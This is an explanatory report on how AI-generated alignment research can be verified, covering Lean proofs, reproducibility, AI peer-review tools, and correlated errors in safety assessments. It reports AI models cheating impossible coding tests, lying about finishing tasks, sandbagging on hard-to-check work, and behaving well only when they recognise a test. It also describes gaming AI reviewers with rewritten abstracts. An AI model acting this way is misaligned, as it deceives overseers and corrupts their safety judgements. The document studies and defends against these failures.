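On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project drew on 715 papers and books.

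Human teams worked far more slowly. Fifteen people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). A month before Axiom's result, another AI system, Anthropic's Claude, turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

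The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the classification. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that a 1986 proof relied on a claim that turned out to be false. The classification was still true, and Axiom, working with the specialists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, proved a new result that got around the gap.

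At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need about 24 working years to read all 43.1 million lines. Van Doorn's version of the theorem itself takes only a few lines. The definitions behind it are much longer, since they have to describe each family and all 26 exceptions, but a few experts can check them. This leaves people far less to read, however trustworthy the agents are.

Even when a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement can be wrong. In *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) describes an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication whose Lean version did not match the theorem in the text. Torres also reports that mathematicians have started a joint project to extract a readable argument from a computer-checked proof that nobody yet understands. In alignment, engineers who don't know why a safety guarantee holds may not notice when a change to the system breaks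 one of its conditions.

### How much alignment research could take this form?

Only a small part of today's alignment research consists of theorems. Almost half of the safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences are on interpretability or alignment training, which are overwhelmingly experimental. If one in ten of the other papers had a theorem as its main result, theorem papers would make up about 5% of the total. This is a guess, and the true share might be 10%, but is unlikely to be near half.

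The share is probably even lower for the work agents produce now, because the agents in Anthropic's August study and in the 936-agent trial mainly ran experiments on language models, and far more of that work can be rerun than proved.

The share could rise if developers give their agents problems with checkable proofs, because the Lean projects suggest that formalising an argument is no longer the bottleneck. Conceptual work, such as on how one AI system can safely oversee another, might benefit most. However, easy checking could also shift effort from more important questions to ones that are easier to formalise.

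### A reproducible result that settles little

A mechanical test can pass because it tests the wrong thing. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a study of AI code auditing that an AI agent designed and ran under a person's direction. Because of a setup mistake, the auditing models examined the wrong program 384 times. Every automated check passed, since each one tested whether the code was identical across the experiment's conditions, and all of them had the same wrong program.

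The problem is harder when the program is correct but the conclusion claims more than its results support. Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions that give it a reason to lie, and it never does. Another team reruns the code with the same random settings and also finds no lies. The result is reproducible, but the model may have been honest only because it recognised the questions as a test.

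Some invented numbers show how much each kind of repetition helps. Suppose a dishonest model lies in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the test questions, ten of the 1,000 will look real to it. Its chance of getting through those without a lie is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. If the developer initially gave the model an 80% chance of being honest, and an honest model always passes, the chance after one perfect test is:

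0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 87%

| Evidence so far | Chance of honesty if a dishonest model recognises 99% of test questions | Chance of honesty if it recognises all of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One perfect test | 87% | 80% |
| The same test, rerun any number of times | 87% | 80% |
| One replication with 1,000 new questions | 92% | 80% |
| Nine such replications | Over 99% | 80% |

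Rerunning the test only confirms that the developer counted correctly. New questions help if some of them fool the model. If none do, even a thousand perfect replications would leave the developer with the original 80%, and the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in real use.

A proof checker such as Lean could verify the statistical theorem that puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on a model's true rate of lying after 1,000 tests find no lies. But the theorem applies only if the tests are a random sample of the model's real conversations, and someone still has to judge whether that condition holds. It fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

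### Effect on break-even soundness

Reproducibility rules raise the detection rate, d, for errors that leave traces in code or data. They can also raise p, the share of sound outputs, if authors or agents fix their work to meet the rules. They can raise V because other researchers can build on a sound result more easily. They both add to and reduce the review cost, c, because computing costs money but saves reviewers' time.

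The greatest danger is a higher false-rejection rate, f. At STAI-X, 113 of the 133 results needed no action from their authors, but 68 of those 113 failed the agent's check. A journal that automatically rejected every result that failed the check would have rejected 60% of the results in which nobody had found a fault.

The next table starts from the usual example, in which one reviewer catches half of the serious flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound work. The first three rows assume that 40% of serious flaws leave traces in the code or data. The check fails 85% of outputs with such flaws and 60% of all other outputs. The 85% is in line with STAI-X, where 17 of 20 problem results failed. Where a person rules on each failure, they reject only outputs with a real fault in the code or data. The costs and the shares of flaws are invented.

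| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Review cost | Break-even soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Automatic rejection of whatever fails the check | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| A person rules on each failure | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| Same, but only 10% of flaws leave traces | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Theorem with a Lean proof, 80% of flaws in the proof | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
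| Lean proof in a safety argument, 20% of flaws in the proof | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.53 |

For experiments, automatic rejection catches more flaws than any other arrangement, but it discards so much good work that the threshold rises. Having a person rule on each failure lowers the threshold by six points. On fuzzy tasks, where most flaws are in the interpretation, the same arrangement does slightly more harm than good.

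A proof checker has by far the largest effect when the theorem is the product. It catches every flaw in the proof, so the reviewer only has to read the statement, definitions and axioms. Fewer than a quarter of the outputs would then have to be sound. Most of that advantage disappears when a developer uses the theorem to argue that a real system is safe, because the most likely flaws are in the assumptions about the system, which the reviewer still has to check.

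## How far do AI tools extend a human reviewer?

In 2026 tests, the best AI reviewers caught between 64% and 81% of the errors that experimenters had planted in papers, often for less than a dollar a paper. People still have to separate real problems from false alarms, and the tools are weaker at detecting what a paper leaves out or judging whether its results matter. When the research is AI-generated, a tool that runs on the same model that wrote the paper may also make the same mistakes.

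Tools can take on five jobs: finding reviewers, screening submissions, writing a critique, checking a reviewer's draft, and judging disputes between authors and reviewers.

### Finding reviewers and screening papers

The founders of the Alignment Journal cite a survey in which 75% of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. Publishers already have software that ranks candidates by topic, workload and conflicts of interest. Some matching programs use citations between papers to infer which topics are related, so they can miss the connection between two communities that study the same problem under different names. A language model might detect that connection, and an editor can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion. The journal has made finding reviewers its first priority for AI tools.

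Publishers also screen submissions automatically for plagiarism, manipulated images and missing ethics statements. Some screens look for AI-written text, which is no help when agents wrote every paper. NeurIPS ran one of these on 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, and 28.2% got the maximum score, which indicates substantial AI use throughout the paper.

The Alignment Journal is working on a more useful screen, which would flag mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical error or an unreliable inference. If it proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism. This would move work from editors to authors, which is reasonable when the author is an agent that costs a few dollars an hour.

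Authors can also run a tool before they submit. In January 2026 ICML offered authors feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which processed about 4,500 papers in roughly 30 minutes each. Only the authors saw the results. A tool used this way raises the share of submitted papers that are sound, but it doesn't help reviewers catch a larger share of flaws.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

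The largest trial of AI critiques took place at the AAAI conference whose committee had nearly tripled. Biswas and colleagues gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised its draft review and revised it. Reviewing the whole conference took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

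Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members and received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. In written comments, they most often complained that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly.

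Of the reviewers and committee members who responded, 47% said the AI review had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. An error that a tool finds is only caught if someone acts on it, and only 13.8% said the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it did not. Some may have read it and found that it supported their view, and others may have ignored it, but the survey results can't be used to distinguish these cases. People with strong opinions about AI reviews may also have been more likely to respond.

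### Checking drafts and settling disputes

AI tools can also give reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a system sent reviewers suggestions on nearly 19,000 reviews. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which only they and the programme chairs saw.

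About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Papers whose reviewers were selected for feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

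Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve existing criticisms, not to suggest new ones. It rarely pointed out that a reviewer had misread the paper, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. The trial therefore shows that AI feedback can make reviews clearer, at about 50 cents per review, but not that it helps reviewers find more errors.

The founders of the Alignment Journal are also considering a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu for settling disputes, in which the author and reviewer would each try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. Allen-Zhu and Xu argue that following two sides of an argument takes less ability than writing a review, so a model could be a good arbitrator before it is a good reviewer. Their experiments used one paper that ICLR rejected in 2025. The founders expect arbitration to work better for factual disputes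 than for disagreements about importance. Arbitration also cannot help with an error that no reviewer has raised.

### Are AI reviews better than expert ones?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on academics' drafts. They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the academics who answered a survey, 88% had rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

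Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then ranked the AI and human reviews overall and on individual topics, which it had chosen from the paper before seeing the reviews. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample.

The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Because AI judges may prefer AI prose, King and Worthington also tested human reviews that they had rewritten in the AI's style.

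This is good evidence that AI can write a more useful report than a paid expert, but the comparison did not measure how many errors either one caught, because nobody had a list of the errors in each paper. A review could therefore contain no false statements, cover every topic and win the comparison while missing the flaw that invalidates the result. The service had also asked its reviewers for comprehensive, constructive advice, not a search for fatal flaws. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

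Two other comparisons from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which ones AI had written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both findings can be right, since one came from analysing the points reviewers raised and the other from editors' ratings, but neither gives a detection rate.

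### How many known errors do the tools catch?

Planted errors provide a more direct test, as they did for the BMJ's human reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had language models insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included misquoted sources, inconsistent numbers, faulty equations and contradictions between sections. They tested twelve systems, including their own tool, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and checks calculations with code.

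*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. Its best system, OpenAIReview, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims, so it can detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by deleting essential information. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system on 783 planted errors.

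| Test | Best system | Errors caught | Best result with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% | 64% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% | 60% |
| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not compared |
| Biswas and colleagues, AI | AAAI-26 system | 64% | 43% |

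BMJ reviewers found only 25% to 33% of the major errors in their test papers. The comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different and the reviewers spent about two hours on each paper. Still, the best tools probably catch more errors of this kind than a typical volunteer does.

How many errors an AI tool catches depends heavily on the model and the instructions. With a one-sentence prompt on the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 64% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, caught 34% with the short prompt and 73% with detailed instructions, using the same model and tools both times. In its astrophysics runs, the agent only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but when given detailed instructions it wrote scripts to check the numbers. Two small models trained specifically on peer reviews caught less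 than 3%.

None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. But a newer model is not always a better reviewer. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for AI to find. Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models created theirs, so the errors may be of a kind that language models notice. Google's Paper Assistant Tool was tested on real mistakes, in mathematics and computer science papers with known errors in their equations or proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that the tool found 89.7% of them, compared with 55.2% for a single pass by the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But someone had already discovered all of these errors, and unnoticed ones may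 be harder to find. Errors in proofs are also the kind that a proof checker could confirm.

### Omissions and false alarms

Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration and about whether the researchers had reported every measure. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because the researchers could have tried many analyses and published only the one that worked. An alignment agent could also report the best of 150 attempts without mentioning the others. Every sentence in its paper might be true, and a tool that reads only the paper would have nothing to flag.

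The tests cover little of the judgement that fuzzy tasks require. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and questions of interpretation from their test because these seldom have an agreed answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a tool would notice when a model had passed an honesty test by recognising the test.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the tools on unaltered papers to measure false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable, and 67% of those that the leading systems raised about machine-learning papers were false.

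Even correct objections take time to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. A reviewer who spent five minutes checking each comment would need more than four hours per paper. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model classed 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms and 17% as trivial.

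### Ratings that authors can raise

Authors can easily manipulate an AI reviewer's rating, which is a problem if editors use the rating without reading the comments. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. In each round, a language model proposed four versions of an abstract, an AI reviewer rated each one several times, and the highest-rated version became the starting point for the next round. After five rounds, they compared eight AI reviews of the new version with eight of the original.

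The best of three rewriting styles significantly raised the ratings of about 38% of the papers, and of more than half of those the AI had clearly rejected. When a rewrite succeeded, Gemini 3 Flash rated the paper an average of 1.31 points higher out of 10, and GPT 5.4 Mini rated it 0.88 points higher. Ratings for scientific soundness also rose, although the experiments hadn't changed. Each paper took about five minutes and cost $1 to process.

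Longer papers were harder to manipulate. The most effective rewriting style succeeded on four of 20 *Nature Communications* articles with Gemini and one with GPT. The single success with GPT is about what the statistical test would produce by chance. But rewrites aimed at one model also raised ratings from others, so hiding which model a journal uses would not be a reliable defence. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) also reports that authors can game AI reviews by changing only a paper's presentation.

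An agent told to maximise an AI reviewer's rating could find these rewrites without intending to deceive. In Anthropic's August study, the agents' score came from benchmarks. If an AI reviewer set the score instead, the same search would reward persuasive wording.

Ratings also change when a model reviews the same paper again, which is why Li and colleagues used eight reviews of each version. In their example, one abstract's eight ratings ranged from 3 to 5. Comments can also change between reviews. The Alignment Journal's founders link to a user's account of a commercial tool, Reviewer3, that produced new objections on every pass, so an author who waits for a report without objections from such a tool may never get one.

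AI ratings contain some information. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human-written and AI-written official reviews, as classified by a detector. Given one accepted and one rejected paper chosen at random, the average AI rating would favour the accepted one 71% of the time, and the average human rating 82% of the time. Because all of these reviews were official, the acceptance decisions depended partly on both kinds of rating. For checking alignment research, however, a specific objection is more useful than either rating, because a person can find out whether it is right.

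### Would a model miss its own mistakes?

Developers already use closely related models to write work and to check it. In Anthropic's August study, both the agents and the checker that read their code ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 misunderstands a statistical test, it may write the wrong analysis and then approve it. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work adds to this concern.

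Some evidence suggests that a model's oversights are systematic. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times and found no additional errors in the repeats. Different models also tend to rate papers similarly. In a simulation on 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' ratings, but only 0.15 between AI and human ratings (1 would mean perfect agreement). Similar ratings don't prove that the reviewers miss the same errors, but they are what one would expect if they did.

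Other evidence is more reassuring. In mathematics, models that check their own solutions step by step can detect some of their mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues' results also allow a rough test of whether models are worse at finding errors planted by their own model family, because Claude planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini planted the machine-learning ones. With detailed instructions, Claude trailed GPT-5.5 by 8 percentage points on Claude's errors and 9 on Gemini's, so it showed no special weakness on its own family's. Gemini did slightly worse by this measure, trailing GPT-5.5 by 24 points on Claude's errors and 30 on its own.

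That test is weak because the two sets of papers came from different fields and the errors were planted deliberately. Unintentional errors are more worrying. To test for those, researchers could have several models write alignment papers, ask experts to find the mistakes, and then have every model review every paper. This would show whether a model catches fewer of the mistakes in its own papers than equally capable models do.

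One remedy is to use a checker from a different company, or checkers from several. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83% of planted errors, while the best single model caught 72%. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding two commercial tools raised this to 93.

These gains are smaller than they would be if the models were independent. Given their individual detection rates, six independent models would have caught more than 99% of the errors Nguyen and colleagues studied. Some errors are harder for all the models, which have also probably learned from much of the same text. Combining tools also gives the reviewer more comments to read. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates.

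Adding a human reviewer may bring more variety than adding another AI model. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 conference papers and found that about 7 paragraphs per paper received comments from both. The AI systems commented on another 15 paragraphs that the people did not, and the people raised 9 concerns about the paper as a whole that no AI system mentioned. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those on novelty and other matters that affect the whole paper.

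### Using a tool without deferring to it

Reviewers who read an AI report first may spend all their time on its objections and never look for others. The Alignment Journal therefore plans to show reviewers the AI report only after they have submitted their own, as it does with reports from other reviewers. They can then check each new objection against the paper and revise their reports. This order can waste time if the AI has found a problem serious enough to make the rest of the review unnecessary, but the journal's founders think that is better than having every reviewer start from the same list of objections.

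The journal can't fully enforce this order because it lets reviewers use their own chatbots. It plans to make reviewers disclose AI use and to hold them responsible for any error they repeat. Editors could also test how much reviewers defer to the tool by adding a false objection to a few AI reports and counting how many reviewers endorse it. They would tell reviewers beforehand that this may happen.

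In a randomised experiment at NeurIPS in 2026, participating reviewers review each paper without a language model, with a model and minimal guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. This should show which method produces the reviews that area chairs find best, but testing which method catches the most errors would require papers with known errors.

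The tools are cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper in Litvak's test. Refine, a commercial service, cost about $50 per paper and caught fewer errors, but it found the most errors that no other system caught. The Alignment Journal expects to pay about $30 per report for this kind of service.

At those prices, reviewing the roughly 4,000 papers a year that Maier's 936 agents could write would cost $1,200 with GPT-5.5 or $200,000 with Refine, compared with $12 million for paid human reviewers. But if GPT-5.5 made 51 comments on each paper and a person spent five minutes checking each one, the checking would take 17,000 hours a year. That is 13% of the estimated time the field would have for reviewing even if researchers spent a tenth of their hours on it. Agents could reduce this burden by writing and running scripts to test the objections, as the guest editor in Maier's trial did, but code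 can't test every objection.

### Effect on break-even soundness

Critique tools mainly raise the detection rate, d. They can lower the review cost, c, by saving reviewers time, but they also raise it by producing comments that someone has to check. The false-rejection rate, f, rises if editors act on objections nobody has checked.

That last effect could be large. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made nine clearly false objections to the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, or 0.6 per paper. If false objections are spread randomly across papers, about 45% of sound papers would receive at least one. An editor who rejected all of these, plus the 10% of the remaining sound papers that an ordinary reviewer wrongly rejects, would reject about half of all sound papers.

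The next table starts from the usual example. It assumes that a tool finds 70% of the checkable flaws the reviewer missed if it is built on a different model from the one that wrote the paper, and 20% if it is built on the same model. It also assumes that neither tool finds any uncheckable flaws, and that checking a tool's comments adds a fifth to the review time, as when a 20-hour review takes four more hours. The 70% is optimistic, because flaws that people miss may be harder for tools to find too, and the 20% is a guess.

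| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Review cost | Break-even soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Tool halves the reviewer's time but finds nothing new | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Tool on a different model, 60% of flaws checkable | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| Tool on the author's model, 60% of flaws checkable | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
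| Tool on a different model, 20% of flaws checkable | 0.57 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Tool on a different model, 60% of flaws checkable, editor rejects on any objection | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |

A tool built on a different model lowers the threshold by about 11 percentage points when most flaws are checkable and a person rules on its objections. Most of that gain disappears if the tool shares the author's blind spots or if most flaws are in the interpretation. When the editor lets the tool decide, the threshold is higher than with no tool, because the extra flaws it catches are worth less than the sound research it rejects.

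## Which errors would survive more human review?

More reviewers, more time and better tools help only with errors that someone can recognise. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that reviewers may be unable to recognise the most dangerous errors in AI-generated alignment research. If so, a developer could check all of the research carefully and still wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

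### What the argument covers

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The agents and researchers combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

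Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with agents that have no hidden goal but still make mistakes, oversell their work or cheat on a test. They set aside the danger that a scheming agent could sabotage this research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developer would then at least know it had failed.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed, because reviewers then tend to make the same mistake. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. A hundred more referees with the same training would probably have believed in it too.

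Bowkis and colleagues argue that assessing a powerful model involves many such tasks, because nobody can safely test it in situations where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity, and then judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour in real use.

Alignment tests can miss behaviour that matters. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes how researchers reproduced the AI behaviours behind a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. They found that today's alignment tests do not screen for most of those behaviours, and thought testers would probably have missed them anyway because designing realistic scenarios takes so much skilled labour. An automated method built on the Petri auditing program did elicit the behaviours, but it used a lot of computing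 power and needed a description of what to look for. Reviewing the existing test results more carefully would not have helped, since the tests did not cover most of the behaviours.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Developers train agents partly on human approval. When reviewers notice an error, they mark the work down, and the agent learns to avoid that kind of error. The errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers don't notice.

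Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain. Reviewers with the same skills would catch about nine of those, so the detection rate would fall from 50% to 18%.

In this example, training still helps, because 41 errors get past the reviewers instead of 50. But people now see far fewer errors and may trust the research too much. Further training could also teach the model new ways to make bad work look right.

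On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving compared this to the board game Go. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a stronger player, who exposes its bad habits. There may be no stronger judge to consult on a fuzzy question about alignment.

Models already misreport their work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples, according to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. These were extreme cases, and both models are now out of date. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. That is one researcher's impression, but it concerns work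 where reviewers are least able to help. People noticed all of these failures, so we can infer little from the figures about how many others they missed.

**Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the file name and behave well. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. The giveaway could also be less obvious, since models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text. Such mistakes can be easy to fix once someone has noticed them, so experience with agents' errors should help reviewers more with these than with mistakes that exploit flaws in human judgement.

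**Arguments people can't follow.** A method for aligning a system far more capable than people might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Experiments with human debaters suggest that this problem can arise well before AI systems are that capable. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win by making a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater might suspect a flaw but could not point to it when the dishonest debater asked where it was.

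Barnes had fixed earlier weaknesses in the debates by changing the rules, but she couldn't fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution. In his account, Irving doesn't say how often the tactic worked, and the debaters were people rather than AI systems. But the example shows that an honest expert can lose to an argument they can't refute, and adding more experts of the same ability might not change the result.

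Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make similar errors. In Anthropic's August study, the agents often settled on one approach to a failure. Chen and colleagues found 98% agreement on sycophancy, and 95% of the methods for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Nearly all of the methods for reducing power-seeking use preference optimisation, so they could share any harmful side effect it has that no benchmark measured. Their similarity doesn't necessarily make them wrong, and on two other failures the agents switched approach when a different one scored better.

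Keeping agents apart might make their errors less alike, but it could also make their research worse. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17% of the possible improvement instead of 23%. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, so the difference could be chance.

Agents may eventually design the measures as well as the methods. A flaw in one agent's measure of honesty would then affect every later study that tried to raise scores on that measure, and those studies might agree closely but all be wrong.

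### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every paper is correct, a developer can combine their evidence incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but it may be much weaker if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. A safe model always passes the test. A scheming model passes half the time if the assumption is true and always if it is false.

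A scheming model's chance of passing any one test is therefore:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%

If the ten papers rely on ten unrelated assumptions, a scheming model passes all ten tests with a probability of 0.55 to the power of 10, or about 0.25%. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is:

(0.2 × 0.0025) / (0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.06%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption. There is a 10% chance that it is false, and then a scheming model passes everything. If it is true, the model has only about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten tests. Its overall chance is:

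0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 10.1%

The chance that the model is scheming is then 2.5%, about 39 times as high as before, although the papers report the same results.

| Evidence | Chance that a scheming model passes every test | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 20% |
| One paper | 55% | 12% |
| Ten papers, ten unrelated assumptions | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| Ten papers, two unrelated assumptions (five papers each) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
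| Ten papers, one shared assumption | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers, one shared assumption | 10.0% | 2.4% |

If a developer willing to accept a 0.1% risk mistook the papers for independent evidence, it would release the model and take a 2.5% risk. Reviewers who read the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong, because each paper could state its assumption openly and report its test accurately.

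Another 90 papers of the same kind would barely help. Investigating their shared assumption would be far more useful. If that work reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the risk remaining after the ten original papers would be about 0.3%. A reviewer's time may therefore be better spent on what the papers have in common than on their individual details.

Errors that papers share are easier to find when reviewers know what the papers have in common. A shared dataset is an obvious link, but two agents may also have picked up the same misconception in training, which is harder to see. Links can also involve more than two papers. For example, if you toss two coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match, knowing one of these facts doesn't help you guess another, but any two determine the third. A reviewer who compared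 papers only in pairs could miss a connection like this.

The links between failures can also change suddenly. Before 2008, financial analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together. When prices fell, far more mortgages defaulted together than they had estimated. In alignment, a new model might learn to influence its own training, and the arguments in every paper that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at once.

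A developer could ask an agent to choose the few most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another and can be used to calculate their combined weight. These could prevent the mistake in the example, but only if someone had thought to include the shared assumption.

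### Would better reviewing be enough?

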